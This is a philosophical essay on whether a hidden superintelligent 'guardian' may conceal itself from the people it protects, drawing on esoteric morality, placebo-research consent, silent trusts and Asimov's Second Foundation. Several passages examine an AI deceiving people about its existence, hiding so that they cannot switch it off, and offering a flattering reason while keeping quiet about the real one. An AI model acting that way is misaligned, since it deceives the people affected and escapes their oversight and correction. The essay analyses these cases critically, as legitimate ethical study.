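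Approval is also a poor guide to whether a policy contains mistakes, because people approve of a policy as they understand it, and they often haven't understood its mistakes. Suppose the guardian diverts a river to save a city, and wells dry up in a village downstream. The villagers may think floods are worth preventing and blame the weather for their dry wells. They have no complaint against the guardian because they don't know it exists. So the case for accountability requires only that people could object if they had the facts, even if nobody objects now.

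De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept this as a reason for openness. They imagine white colonial administrators debating how best to govern the local people without being able to consult them. Such administrators will tend to persuade themselves that whatever suits the empire is best.

A superintelligence might claim that it doesn't need anyone to correct it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Luban replies to officials who say they know best that they must first show they know *better* than the public, and that the ways societies choose their leaders give no assurance of this. A superintelligence could easily show this about rivers. It is less clear that it would know better than people themselves how much they mind being deceived, and its case for secrecy depends on that. Still, a few trusted inspectors could find many mistakes, so the need to correct errors doesn't by itself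 require telling everyone.

### Who decides that secrecy has better effects

A guardian that hides for people's own good has judged that knowing about it would do them more harm than good. Pitseys, in *Why the Deliberative Ideal Justifies Publicity*, argues that people in its position are not entitled to make that judgement alone. He writes about political negotiation and accepts that openness can make it worse. Politicians who argue in public play to their supporters, avoid unpopular ideas and hesitate to change their minds, because a concession looks like a defeat. Pitseys advised a party in the talks on reforming the Belgian state, when the country went more than 500 days without a federal government. He thinks the negotiators could not have found common ground without being able to try out proposals that everyone would then read and delete.

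Pitseys first replies that negotiating behind closed doors produces the same faults. Four of the eight parties in the Belgian talks had wanted a single nationwide constituency to elect some federal representatives. Newspapers discussed the idea at length and the other four parties never explicitly rejected it, but the best-connected negotiators kept it off the agenda. Eventually, saying "twenty-seven", the number of newly elected Flemish nationalists, was enough to end the matter before the negotiators had discussed it. One set of talks can't show that secrecy is generally worse, and he claims only that nobody can be sure whether secrecy or publicity is better.

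Pitseys's main argument would apply even if secrecy improved the discussion. People disagree about what makes a discussion good and how much its quality matters compared with being able to follow it. If the negotiators settle this among themselves, outsiders "cannot debate the conditions underlying their exclusion". He therefore bases the case for publicity on political equality rather than on publicity's results.

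The same argument applies to a guardian that hides to keep people careful. Evidence from drivers and cyclists suggests that people often become only slightly less careful when they know they are protected, and someone who knew about the guardian could cite this evidence to dispute its forecast. She could also say that she would accept more accidents to know the truth. The argument requires only that reasonable people might disagree about whether the benefits of secrecy are worth the ignorance, so she need not object to being protected.

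If nobody would disagree, little of the argument remains. Fire drills are roughly like this, and everyone also hears the alarm and can complain afterwards. Pitseys doubts that a later review would be enough for political negotiations, because insiders control what outsiders see. A permanently hidden guardian would never face such a review. Pitseys allows secrecy that is compatible with equal political rights.

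### Government House

Amartya Sen and Bernard Williams used the phrase "Government House utilitarianism" for a morality that a few people apply to everyone else without telling them. A Government House was a colonial governor's residence. Williams was attacking Sidgwick's division of society into enlightened utilitarians, who can handle complicated exceptions to moral rules, and ordinary people, who can't.

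His complaint is about equal standing, and about how the people who know regard and treat the people who don't. It doesn't depend on whether the colonised people dislike any particular decision. They may be pleased with a new road and still have reason to resent a governor who thinks they aren't fit to hear why he built it.

Another, more practical worry, which De Lazari-Radek and Singer concede, is that members of an elite will feel superior and easily convince themselves that they deserve privileges, as nobles did over peasants and men over women. A guardian that wanted nothing for itself would not have this fault. It would not have to think people stupid either, since even perfectly rational people would take less care if they knew about the policy. But it would still treat their true beliefs as a hazard it had to manage. We accept this from the father behind the bus partly because his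 daughter will grow up, whereas the guardian's secrecy has no such end.

The complaint about unequal standing is stronger if any humans share the secret, because some people will think it silly to demand equal standing with a far more capable being. If no human knows about the guardian, people are at least equally ignorant. But somebody presumably built it, and if its builders know what it does and keep quiet, they are in much the same position as the governor. The head teacher isn't, even though she knows the time of the drill and the pupils don't, because she would happily let someone else surprise her with the next one.

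### The kindly master

Some complaints about a hidden guardian would apply equally to an open one. The philosopher Philip Pettit, whose view Eggleston summarises, defines freedom as the absence of domination. One party dominates another when it can exercise arbitrary power over the other's affairs, and power is arbitrary when nothing forces its holder to track the interests of those under it. A slave with a kindly master is therefore unfree, even if the master never interferes with her.

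On this definition, Tegmark's benevolent dictator dominates people as thoroughly as his protector god does. So does a standby guardian that never acts, because domination depends on what it could do. People under such a guardian have real achievements, but they still have a master. Sparrow's complaint that people would be like pets is similar, since learning who is in charge doesn't improve a pet's position.

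We can identify complaints of this kind by imagining that the guardian announces itself and changes nothing else. The engineer's complaint that it fooled her would then apply only to the past, but the complaint about domination would still apply. Domination is therefore a reason to reject the guardian, but not by itself a reason to require publicity. If the guardian hides because people would resist it on this ground, its secrecy is objection-dependent.

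Secrecy makes domination harder to end, because people can demand a court to review the guardian's decisions, or an off switch, only if they know there is something to review or switch off. This reason for disclosure depends on objecting to the guardian's power, so someone content to have a kindly master would not share it.

Eggleston argues that Pettit's view doesn't rule out all secret morality. One of his reasons is that power isn't arbitrary when it serves people's common interests, and secrecy might sometimes serve them. This seems to overlook Pettit's requirement that something *force* the powerful to track people's interests. The kindly master serves his slave's interests without anything forcing him to. Eggleston is more convincing when he points out that Pettit treats freedom from domination as a goal to promote, not a rule that nobody may break. Pettit could accept a hidden guardian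 if it were the only way to prevent a much worse tyranny.

### The defence of esoteric morality

Esoteric morality is the view that some acts are right only if they stay secret, and that this view may itself need to stay secret. Its defenders are consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. If an act does more good in secret, they see no reason to call it wrong just because it would do harm in the open.

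The dispute is only indirectly relevant to the guardian, because it is mainly about hiding moral principles, whereas the guardian hides a fact about the world. But if a general publicity requirement fails even for moral principles, it would be odd to insist on it for everything else.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer support Sidgwick with several cases. In one, they suppose that comfortably off people ought to give away everything they can spare, but that saying so would make many of them cynical about morality and raise less than asking for 10%. A consequentialist should then ask for 10% in public, give more herself, and recommend more in private to the rare person who would do it. In another, a general quietly lets off a deserter who has two small children, because the army would fight less well if soldiers learned that fathers could desert without punishment. In the most notorious case, a surgeon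 could secretly kill a patient on the operating table and use his organs to save four others. De Lazari-Radek and Singer say this would be right if the surgeon could be certain that it would stay secret, but that nobody should ever recommend it.

These cases need secrecy for different reasons. The general's reason is largely effect-dependent, since a soldier could agree that the children need their father and still be more tempted to run. People who balk at giving away everything do object, but mostly because the policy is demanding, and Luban's repair discounts that kind of objection. The surgeon needs secrecy largely because patients would object to his killing them, and they would have excellent grounds. So one can reject the surgeon's secrecy and accept the general's, and the guardian who wants to keep climbers careful is much closer to the general. Voiron and Puumala (2025) discuss esoteric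 morality and climate change, where consequentialism may not condemn an individual's contribution. A consequentialist who believed this might keep quiet for the general's reason, because people who heard it might fly more even if they still wanted emissions to fall.

Rawls and the philosopher Bernard Gert make publicity part of the definition of a moral principle. De Lazari-Radek and Singer answer that a definition can't settle whether it is ever right to act in secret, because that is a moral question. Scanlon thinks that morality consists of principles we can justify to others, and they reply that their paper justifies esoteric morality to its readers. This is a good reply about the principle of esoteric morality, but the general still can't justify himself to his troops.

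They nonetheless think that consequentialists should usually avoid esoteric morality. A shared moral code builds trust, and a society has to teach its morality to children, which is hard to do in secret. They also argue that people who are deceived about the reasons for a rule don't learn to think critically about them. They even say readers ought to find their conclusion repugnant, because it is good for people to react that way.

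De Lazari-Radek and Singer's main opponent is Brad Hooker, who thinks that right acts are those allowed by the moral code that would have the best results if nearly everyone accepted it. He rejects Sidgwick's secrecy as "paternalistic duplicity" even when it does the most good. But his code also requires people to prevent disasters, and de Lazari-Radek and Singer use this against him. They imagine a country that can survive an invasion only if its soldiers never leave their posts without orders, because most of them can't judge when resistance is hopeless. One soldier who can judge this sees that resistance is hopeless and escapes. A television reporter asks him why he left. If he tells the truth, other soldiers may start making exceptions too, and the country may fall. Hooker's rule about preventing disasters therefore seems to require the soldier to lie.

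Hooker replies in *Publicity in morality* (2010) that moral rules must be suitable for teaching, public acknowledgement and justifying one's behaviour to others. If we assess every act by its results, including acts of blaming and punishing, he says, then an act can be right even though others ought to punish the person who did it. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can accept this, but it separates "right" from almost everything people use the word for. In *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules* (2016), Hooker starts from a claim his opponents accept, that people should make decisions by the best public rules. He argues that if nobody should be blamed for following those rules, there is strong reason to think that the rules determine what is permissible.

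Hooker's view can allow a guardian to stay hidden, but only if its secrecy is justified by a rule that people could live with openly. Parents could teach their children the rule "A protector may hide if knowledge of it would cause a catastrophe." The rule "A protector may hide whenever it thinks that people are better off ignorant" is much less likely to belong to the best public code, since people who accepted it would have reason to distrust anyone powerful.

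#### Parfit on theories that tell people not to believe them

A moral theory is self-effacing if it implies that everyone should believe some other theory. Consequentialism might be self-effacing if people who aimed directly at the best results wasted time calculating, made excuses for themselves and became unreliable friends. Williams thought a theory would no longer deserve its name if it disappeared from everyone's thinking in this way.

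Derek Parfit's answer in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which Eggleston quotes, separates the question of which theory we ought morally to try to believe from the question of which theory is true. A theory that recommends a false belief for its good effects doesn't contradict itself, because it doesn't imply that the belief is true. Parfit admits that it would be natural to hope for a simpler truth, but he doesn't think the hope is evidence. He also thinks that consequentialism would probably be only partly self-effacing, since the world would be unlikely to go best if nobody believed it.

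Given Parfit's distinction, we can't conclude that something is wrong with the guardian's policy just because people would be better off not knowing it. But the distinction doesn't show that it is permissible to *make* people ignorant. The engineer can grant that a false belief did her good and still ask what entitled the guardian to give it to her.

#### Whether a publicity condition begs the question

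Eggleston argues against even the weakest publicity condition, which rules out a theory only if it could sometimes require that nobody believe it. People can't stop believing something at will, so a theory can require that nobody believe it only by requiring acts that would cause this, such as changing what schools teach. The condition therefore restricts how people may act. Consequentialists think that results decide how people may act, so anyone who asserts the condition against them without argument assumes what they deny.

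He also argues that almost every theory fails the condition:

1. A theory tells people to prevent disasters when they can do so at little cost to themselves.
2. Someone can prevent a disaster only by doing something that makes everybody stop believing the theory.
3. The theory tells her to do it.
4. So the theory sometimes requires that nobody believe it.

The same thing happens to Kant's theory if a person has to choose between telling a lie and making all rational beings give up Kantianism. Only a theory that made its own survival the highest duty would avoid this, and Eggleston thinks such a theory would be absurd.

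Eggleston admits that the example is far-fetched, but it is enough to show that publicity can't be an absolute requirement. Publicity may still have some weight. Eggleston himself quotes David Brink, who thinks that a theory is less plausible if it violates publicity in the actual world, but not if it does so only in imaginary circumstances. People who defend publicity as a moral claim and give reasons for it can also answer the charge of begging the question more easily. The engineer's interest in a true picture and the villagers' interest in finding out about their wells are such reasons. Consequentialists can dispute how much these interests weigh, but they can't dismiss them as a definition. Avoiding a war could plausibly outweigh them if exposing a guardian would cause one, but it is harder to see how getting people to carry ropes could be enough to justify a guardian's hiding.

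#### Cholbi's diagnosis

Michael Cholbi (2020) agrees that many familiar objections to esoteric morality fail. Consequentialists can answer the charges of deception and elitism by saying that these are usually, but not always, wrong. His own objection is about evidence. Any moral theory distributes benefits and burdens, and it is justified only if that distribution is justified. The people who live with a burden are the best witnesses to how heavy it is. Someone who has never had a child, or never watched a friend die in combat, can't fully learn what it is like from other people's descriptions. So nobody can justify a distribution of burdens without consulting the people who will bear them. Those people may be wrong or selfish, as Scrooge was, but the assessment has to start with their testimony.

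This shows only that insiders must ask outsiders about their burdens, which they could do without revealing the theory. Cholbi therefore adds that the parts of a moral theory depend on each other. If outsiders find their burdens unacceptable, any part of the theory might need to change, and insiders who have listened to them about burdens need a reason to ignore their views on the rest. He concludes that the whole theory must be open to everyone. This step is weaker, because relying on people's reports of their burdens doesn't require consulting them about the whole theory. A doctor relies on her patient to say where it hurts, but she doesn't have to let him choose between theories of inflammation. Cholbi could reply that people have more to contribute to morality than to medicine. That is plausible, but it makes the argument less purely about evidence.

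Cholbi also responds to Eggleston's example. People who believe a theory could decide together that some of them should stop relying on it in an emergency, just as a constitution can let a president suspend parts of it in a crisis. That would not be esoteric, because everyone would have had the chance to accept the arrangement. This response doesn't cover someone who has to act alone and immediately, or a case in which everyone ends up not believing the theory.

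The first half of Cholbi's argument applies to the guardian even if nobody objects to being protected. A hidden guardian could learn a good deal about people's burdens by watching them, or by asking how they would feel about an imaginary protector. But it can't ask the engineer how thirty years of deception have burdened her without first telling her that she was deceived.

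## Agreeing in advance not to be told

Before the flood engineer chose a career, somebody could have asked her whether she would let a guardian, if one existed, deceive her about the danger to her city. People often agree not to know things. Poker players accept that their opponents will bluff, and patients in drug trials accept that their pills may contain only sugar. If the engineer had agreed, she would find it much harder to complain that the guardian had made a fool of her.

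### Publishing the rule but not the secret

Second-order publicity means making public the general rule that permits some secrets, while keeping the secrets themselves. For example, the police can announce that they sometimes carry out raids without warning, but not say when the next one will be.

An agency that gives a Glomar response refuses to confirm or deny that a document exists, which hides the document's existence as well as its contents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy formulates a public rule that allows this response if the agency has a legitimate reason to deny access, and if revealing that reason or whether the document exists would defeat the purpose of denying access. Publishing the rule need not defeat that purpose, as long as people can debate which reasons are legitimate and somebody checks how the agency uses them. But the agency must give the same response whether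 or not the document exists. If it said so whenever it had nothing, people would soon learn that a refusal meant there was a document.

A policy can therefore fail Kant's test under a detailed description and pass under a general one. Almost anything passes if the description is vague enough. Luban's imaginary courts, which aim at peace while letting people think they aim at justice, can't publish that policy. But they could publish the principle that an institution may pursue one legitimate goal by letting people believe it is pursuing another. Gosseries and Parr think that even "any means should be deemed appropriate if they serve the utilitarian ideal" would probably pass. They leave open how specific a maxim should be, but if it must be very specific, police raids fail the test.

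One way to judge whether a rule is specific enough is to ask whether someone who had accepted it would have a new complaint on learning what was done under it. Pupils who have accepted surprise fire drills have nothing new to object to when the alarm rings. But people who had accepted that institutions may mislead the public about their goals might still be appalled to learn that a court had convicted an innocent man to prevent a riot.

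By this standard, the rule "a protector may hide if people are better off not knowing" is far too vague. The engineer could accept it and still object that nobody had warned her it could mean thirty years of unnecessary walls. A better rule would specify roughly how much of her life might rest on a false belief, who would check the protector, and when she would learn the truth.

### Consent to deception in medical research

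Researchers who study the placebo effect, the improvement people can get from a treatment with no active ingredient, have written rules of this kind. They need the rules because the effect depends largely on what people expect, and researchers often change those expectations by lying.

In an ordinary blinded placebo trial, participants know that they will get either a drug or a placebo, and neither they nor the researchers know which. Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005) point out in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* that this requires researchers to withhold information but not to tell anyone anything false. In the "balanced placebo design", by contrast, researchers give some people a drug and others a placebo, and within each group they tell some that they have the drug and others that they have the placebo, so two of the four resulting groups are told something false. The design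 separates the effect of a drug from the effect of believing one has taken it, just as an experimenter might want to separate the effects of a guardian's protection from the effects of knowing about it.

Miller and colleagues propose a compromise they call authorized deception, in which investigators tell people before they consent that some of what they are told will be inaccurate, without saying what. Their model consent form states that the investigators have "intentionally misdescribed certain aspects of the study" and that valid results depend on this. It also states that an independent ethics committee has confirmed that the form describes the major risks and benefits accurately, and that the investigators will explain the deception at the end.

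Miller and colleagues concede that this is not fully informed consent, but they think it respects people more than the usual practice of deceiving them and explaining afterwards. In their view, an explanation can reduce the harm but doesn't cancel the wrong, just as restitution doesn't cancel a crime. If they are right, a guardian that revealed itself to the engineer on her seventieth birthday would do something worthwhile but would not make up for the decades of secrecy.

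Miller and colleagues also discuss an experiment in which patients with irritable bowel syndrome received painful stimulation and false information about their treatments from the gastroenterologist they normally consulted. They think a patient's own doctor should not do this even with safeguards, because the patient relies on the doctor to tell the truth. This objection counts against a guardian, because people would rely on a guardian much more than they rely on a stranger in a laboratory.

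The philosopher Um (2024), in *Honesty in Human Subject Research*, thinks the model consent form is too general. Um holds that people can waive their right not to be deceived, but that a "global" waiver covering unspecified aspects of a study is not enough. One remedy is to specify what the deception may be about. Poker players have waived the right for the cards in each other's hands, so a bluff is not dishonest, but they haven't waived it for cards up each other's sleeves. Researchers could similarly tell participants that they may deceive them only about how effective a pill is.

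Um's other remedy, "disjunctive informing", is to tell participants that the pill may be an active drug or sugar and ask whether they would accept both. This avoids lying, but Um's claim that it would not change people's beliefs about the pill's effectiveness is doubtful, because someone who knows that her pill may be sugar has less reason to expect relief than someone who believes that it is a powerful painkiller. A guardian that used this method would tell people that a guardian might exist, and their behaviour would then depend on how likely they thought that was.

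### Does the warning spoil the effect?

Authorized deception is useful only if warning people about a deception doesn't always make it fail. Martin and Katz (2010), in *Inclusion of authorized deception in the informed consent process*, tested this with 40 adults, mostly university students. They told everyone that the study was testing a new anaesthetic cream called Alevocaine, which was really an ordinary moisturizer. They randomly chose 20 people to receive, in writing and aloud, the warning that Miller and colleagues recommend.

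The experimenters first measured how painful each participant found various levels of heat on the forearm. They then applied the same moisturizer to two patches of skin, calling it "Alevocaine" on one and a control cream on the other. During practice trials, they secretly lowered the heat on the Alevocaine patch from a level the participant rated 6 out of 10 to one she rated 3, so that the cream seemed to work. In the final test, they applied the hotter level to both patches and measured the placebo effect as the difference between the two pain ratings.

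It averaged 1.05 points among people who had been warned and 1.40 among those who hadn't. A difference of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.57). Nine of the 20 people who had been warned wondered whether the drug was real, but so did seven of the 20 who hadn't. Nobody declined to take part after reading the warning or withdrew their data after learning the truth.

The experiment is too small to show that the warning makes no difference. Ratings varied so much between people (the standard deviations were 1.43 and 2.35) that the results are consistent with anything from the warning reducing the placebo effect by about 1.6 points to increasing it by about 0.9. A reduction of 1.6 would be larger than the whole effect in the group without a warning. The participants had also just felt the cream apparently work, which may have persuaded them more than any consent form could.

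The participants' preferences depended on whether they had been warned. Of the 20 who had been, 13 clearly preferred it that way, and seven of those said they would otherwise have felt angry, disappointed or cheated. Only three of the 20 who had not been warned said they would rather have been. Ten of the others thought a warning would have made them suspicious and distorted their answers. So people who learn of a deception only afterwards may mind it less than people who imagine discovering one. But Martin and Katz suggest that the unwarned participants may also have hidden their annoyance from the experimenter who had just deceived them.

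Miller and colleagues describe earlier experiments that also found no effect from forewarning. In one, psychology students expected painful electric shocks that never came. Telling some of them that psychologists occasionally use deception did not change their anxiety or their pulse. In another, 68 students judged who was responsible for a rape after reading a trial transcript and receiving true or false information about the verdict. A warning that the researchers might misinform them did not change their judgments. Psychology students, however, may expect deception even without a warning. *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, a paper on experimental economics, also reports that forewarning tends not to change behaviour, although some of the evidence is mixed.

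Later researchers have used the warning without testing it. Fuhr and Werle (2018), in *Mental Training for Better Achievement*, warned all 103 students and found that telling them they were receiving effective mental training did not improve their concentration. Since every student was warned, we can't tell whether the warning was the reason. Necka, Akintola and colleagues (2025), in *Isolating Brain Mechanisms of Expectancy Effects on Pain*, told 40 volunteers that they might receive misleading information if assigned to a particular condition. The researchers misled all 40, so the warning was itself somewhat misleading. This study also had no comparison group without a warning.

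### Inheritances that the heir doesn't know about

The closest legal precedent for a hidden benefactor is a silent trust. In a trust, one person (the settlor) gives property to another (the trustee) to manage for somebody else (the beneficiary). A trustee normally has to keep the beneficiary informed, but in a silent trust the settlor forbids this for some time. The ACTEC Foundation's *Silent Trusts* explains that settlors often do this because they fear their children will lose the drive to succeed on their own if they know how rich they are. This reason is effect-dependent, since the children would presumably be pleased to have the money.

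A beneficiary who has never heard of a trust can't notice that the trustee is stealing from it. Curry's *Agents in Secrecy* (2011) reports that, for this reason, judges traditionally let settlors restrict what beneficiaries learned but always entitled them to the information they needed to enforce the trust, starting with the fact that it existed. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law from 2000, kept a strong duty to inform. By 2011 more than twenty American jurisdictions had adopted parts of the code, but none had copied this duty word for word, and most of the changes weakened it. TL4 HNW Magazine (2025) lists seven states that permit silent trusts, including Delaware, Nevada and Tennessee. It is less clear that silent trusts are allowed elsewhere. Walkers' *Trustees duties to notify discretionary beneficiaries* (2026) reports the view that a settlor probably can't release trustees from accountability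 to people who don't know there is anything to enforce.

The American solution is to inform somebody else. Under the Delaware Code's *Effect of provisions of instrument* (2025), a "designated representative" can act for the beneficiary while the trust is silent and take the trustee to court. The Delaware Code's *Designated representatives of trusts* (2025) presumes that this person has a legal duty to act in the beneficiary's interests, and allows representatives for people not yet born. In Ohio, according to Vorys' *Silent Trusts*, the settlor can choose anyone except the trustee as the representative, who must act in good faith to protect the beneficiary. Kozusko, in *In Defense of Quiet Trusts*, asks why the law should forbid silence if someone other than the beneficiary can hold the trustee to account.

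A guardian could also have representatives, a small group of people who would know about it, inspect its decisions and complain on behalf of the villagers whose wells it had dried up. But this would put the representatives in the colonial governor's position, and the villagers still wouldn't have consented. An heir with a representative hasn't agreed to anything either, and the settlor usually chooses the representative. A settlor can at least say that the money was hers to leave to anyone, but whoever built the guardian has no such claim over other people's lives.

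In Delaware, a settlor can remove a beneficiary's right to know only "for a period of time", such as until the beneficiary reaches a certain age or the settlor dies. The statute sets no maximum, but the Delaware law firm Young Conaway (2017) reports that most practitioners favour a "reasonable" period.

In *Letting Go of the Dead Hand Part II* (2024), Anani, Flubacher and colleagues, who advise wealthy families, think that even this is usually a mistake. In their experience, beneficiaries inevitably find out, perhaps from relatives or a tax form, and the discovery badly damages their relationship with the trustee. A trustee who can't talk to a beneficiary also struggles to judge what she needs. Anani and colleagues accept silence for some young people, but think that it "quickly becomes absurd" as they grow older. This is professional opinion, not a study, but any guardian that has to explain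 where money came from, or why an asteroid is missing, would face similar practical problems.

### A public rule makes people suspicious

A participant in a placebo study doesn't know which statement is false, but she knows the study exists and who is running it. A protector god hides its existence, so authorized deception is a poor model for its secrecy. Um says the proposed remedies may not work for covert research, where people don't know they are taking part.

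The beneficiary of a silent trust isn't told that it exists, but the law that permits such trusts is public. Knowing the law reveals little by itself, because what a person can infer from it depends on what else she knows. A young woman whose parents drive an old van has little reason to think that she has a secret fortune, but one whose parents own a shipping line may well wonder. In a world where everybody knows that superintelligent AIs are possible, everybody has a similar reason to wonder whether something is being kept from them.

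Suppose people think there is an even chance that somebody has built a guardian. If the law requires any guardian to announce itself, and people trust guardians to obey, then when they hear no announcement they can conclude that no guardian exists. If the law is then changed to permit guardians to hide, and people expect that any guardian would do so, they can no longer conclude anything from the lack of an announcement, and they go back to thinking the chance is one half. The change in the law has made them suspicious without revealing any particular guardian.

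The earlier model of a person deciding how much care to take can show the effect of this suspicion. If she thinks there is a guardian with probability *q*, she expects it to avert a share *b* = 0.9*q* of her losses, so her care is 0.8(1 − 0.9*q*). The table gives the total cost of her behaviour when an accident also does harm *D* to other people, assuming for simplicity that *D* is the same with or without a guardian.

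| Probability she gives a guardian | Care | Total cost if there is a guardian | Total cost if there isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 42 + 0.2*D* | 60 + 0.2*D* |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 35.8 + 0.27*D* | 60.3 + 0.27*D* |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 17.7 + 0.56*D* | 68.1 + 0.56*D* |
| 1 | 0.08 | 9.6 + 0.92*D* | 92.4 + 0.92*D* |

A person who thinks there is a 10% chance of a guardian takes almost as much care as someone who has never heard of one, but at 50% her care falls by nearly half. This drop can be good if a guardian does exist, because complete secrecy leads people to take more care than is good for them, while openness leads them to take too little for the good of others. A 50% belief is better overall than either when *D* is between 22.5 and 67.5. When *D* is 45, it happens to produce exactly the care that is best for everyone together, as a charge for harming others would.

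If people suspect there is a guardian when there is none, they become careless without being protected. With *D* at 45, half-belief reduces the total loss from 51 to 42.9 if there is a guardian, but raises it from 69 to 93.3 if there isn't. A defender of second-order publicity who argued that the guardian should let people publish the rule and accept their suspicion would be counting only the cases where a guardian exists.

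People who choose a rule in advance don't know whether they will have a guardian, so they have to consider both cases. If the chance of a guardian really is one half, the average loss is 42.9 + 0.56*D* under a rule that permits hiding and 34.8 + 0.56*D* under a rule that requires every guardian to announce itself. *D* doesn't affect the comparison because the average number of accidents is the same under both rules. The loss is 8.1 lower under the announcement rule because people know whether they have a guardian, so they take care when they are in danger and relax when they aren't, instead of being half-careful all the time.

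The same is true for any other probability strictly between 0 and 1, as long as people have estimated it correctly. If a guardian would also reduce the harm to other people, the announcement rule does even better, because more of the accidents happen where a guardian is present to soften them. The exact tie in the number of accidents depends on the model's simple formula for the cost of care, and with a different formula, one rule might lead to somewhat more accidents than the other.

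A hidden guardian is hard to justify by its effect on caution if the rule permitting it is public. Hiding the guardian keeps people careful only to the extent that they underestimate the chance that it exists, and a well-understood public rule would correct that mistake. Publication weakens Kant's argument about virtue much less, because that argument requires only that people be uncertain whether there is a guardian. The effect of suspicion on people's sense that their work matters is less clear. The engineer might build her walls just as keenly with an even chance that the city needed them, or she might find the doubt worse than knowing they weren't needed.

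### Who would vote for ignorance?

Complete secrecy might still attract people who endanger one another. Suppose a town consists of identical climbers, each of whom risks landing on the others, and *D* is 60. If a guardian exists and nobody knows, each climber bears an average loss of 54, counting both her own losses and the harm that other people's accidents do to her. If everybody knows, each bears 64.8. They would all prefer that nobody knew, with each giving up her own knowledge in exchange for her neighbours' caution. Nobody would be sacrificing anyone else or deciding what was good for them.

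This is the strongest case for agreeing not to know, but it requires a way to make people forget that they agreed. The agreement also gives each climber a reason to cheat, because secretly learning the truth saves her 32.4 whatever the others do. Each would therefore most like to be the only person who knows.

The unanimity disappears once people differ. A hermit whom no falling climber can reach gains nothing from other people's caution, so ignorance would raise her cost from 9.6 to 42, and she would vote against it. So would an astronomer who belongs to the town but values knowing the truth about the sky at more than 10.8, which is all she gains from general ignorance. Even the identical climbers would do better to charge each other for accidents, which would bring the cost down to 50.4 without deceiving anyone. They would choose ignorance only if they had no good way of collecting the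 charge.

Actual people also differ about deception itself. Everyone whom Martin and Katz invited agreed to it, but they risked only an unpleasant session for $20. *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* reports interviews with patients and doctors about a trial with higher stakes. One patient thought that no improvement in the results could justify undermining trust. A general practitioner doubted that patients who learned that doctors had lied about a trial could still believe what doctors told them about their health. In *Placebo acceptability in chronic pain patients*, patients rated how much a hidden placebo would reduce trust, even if it had improved their condition, at 5.6 out of 10 on average, compared with 3.2 for an open placebo with the same result.

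### What people would have agreed to

Since a guardian can't easily hold a vote, it might argue that people *would* agree if asked. Doctors rely on a similar argument when they operate on an unconscious patient, whom nobody can ask in time. But the guardian could ask people and chooses not to, because the question would reveal the policy.

A guardian might also avoid asking people to agree to secrecy because it expects too many to refuse. Miller and colleagues argue that if the warning about deception in their consent form reduced enrolment, this would indicate that people do not wish to be deceived, and would cast doubt on deceiving them without a warning. If a guardian did not ask for this reason, its reason for secrecy would be objection-dependent, even if it first kept the secret only so that people would stay careful.

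Um denies that knowing what a reasonable person would accept can replace asking the person involved. Suppose a researcher deceives a participant about something trivial because hardly anyone would care, but this participant cares a great deal. She may have no good reason to care, but she didn't need one to refuse, and the researcher took that choice away from her. Um does allow that saving a life can justify a deception, but the justification is then the life saved rather than any presumed consent.

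Requiring actual consent seems too strict for small deceptions. Head teachers don't ask each pupil to consent to surprise fire drills, and it is enough that almost all of them would agree if asked. The more of a person's life a deception affects, the less reasonable it is for her to rely on someone else's guess about whether she would agree. Hypothetical agreement can still show that a guardian is not exploiting people. It gives the guardian a good answer if the engineer accuses it of using her, but not if she asks why it didn't let her decide.

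Consent in research also depends on being able to leave. Martin and Katz's participants could stop at any time and withdraw their data, and a poker player can go home. A woman who agreed at twenty to let a guardian hide from her might regret it at forty, but she would not know whether there was anything to withdraw from. The guardian could offer to answer anyone who asked, but then one person who asked could tell everyone else.

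Later generations have not agreed to anything. The Delaware Code lets a representative act for people not yet born, but managing their money for them doesn't mean they have consented. Each generation could instead vote on whether a guardian may hide, even if none exists. The vote would remind everyone that there might be one, and it would be meaningful only if a vote against hiding required any existing guardian to reveal itself. Voters couldn't check that a guardian had obeyed, since a world whose guardian ignored the vote would look the same as a world without one.

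A time limit would let people find out eventually, as participants do at the end of a study and most heirs to silent trusts do by middle age. But in *The Costs of Deception*, a review of psychological research, Ortmann and Hertwig (2002) found that people who have been deceived become suspicious. A population that had once learned of a hidden guardian would think another one likely, so a guardian that kept its promise to reveal itself could probably never hide from the same people again.

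## Telling the two reasons apart in practice

People would want to know why a guardian needed to hide before they agreed to let it. "You would stop taking care of yourselves" is a much easier reason to accept than "you would try to switch me off", so a guardian with both reasons would be tempted to mention only the first. The approval question and the behaviour question distinguish the two reasons in principle, but someone has to answer them, and the person who knows most about a secret is usually the one keeping it.

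### Hidden guardians in *Second Foundation*

The guardians in Isaac Asimov's novel *Second Foundation* (1953) have both reasons for secrecy. The mathematician Hari Seldon has learned to predict the behaviour of very large populations and left a thousand-year Plan for building a better galactic empire. The scientists of the First Foundation carry out the Plan without knowing its details. The psychologists of the Second Foundation guard it in secret and can adjust other people's emotions when events go wrong.

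Their leader, the First Speaker, asks a student why the group has to hide. The student answers that Seldon's predictions would fail if many people learned key details of the Plan. This reason is purely effect-dependent, since it would apply even to people who loved the Plan. The First Speaker calls the answer "quite incomplete" because it explains only why they must hide the Plan. They must also hide themselves, because people would resent a ruling class of psychologists and fight it.

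Earlier in the same conversation, the student had said that people would resent such rulers, but he hadn't thought of this as a reason for secrecy. The First Speaker admits that nobody has ever made the point in class. The guardians therefore teach their recruits the more flattering reason and leave them to work out the other. They may not intend to mislead anyone, since an organisation can come to believe its more flattering reason by repeating it.

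The First Speaker's correction suggests examining a secret with mixed reasons by comparing what each reason requires people to hide with what they actually hide. The student's reason explains why the guardians hide the details of the Plan, but they also hide their own existence, which needs another explanation.

A week later, the student finds an effect-dependent reason for that too. Decades earlier, the guardians had to reveal themselves to stop a conqueror. When the people of the First Foundation knew only that a Plan existed, they were confident they would succeed but didn't know when or how, and they worked hard. Now they know that somebody "watches their every step and will not let them fall". The student calculates that most of them will stop trying and a few will turn hostile.

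Asimov gives each reaction to a different character. Poli, a housemaid, grumbles about a coming war and thinks the other Foundation should stop it now, since "They'll do it anyway in the end". Her employer, the scientist Toran Darell, hates the guardians for controlling his destiny and is secretly working out how to detect them. The reason for hiding the guardians from Poli would be effect-dependent, while the reason for keeping the same secret from Darell would be objection-dependent. Darell also complicates the idea that knowing of a protector takes the meaning out of life, because fighting the guardians is what has given his life meaning since his wife died.

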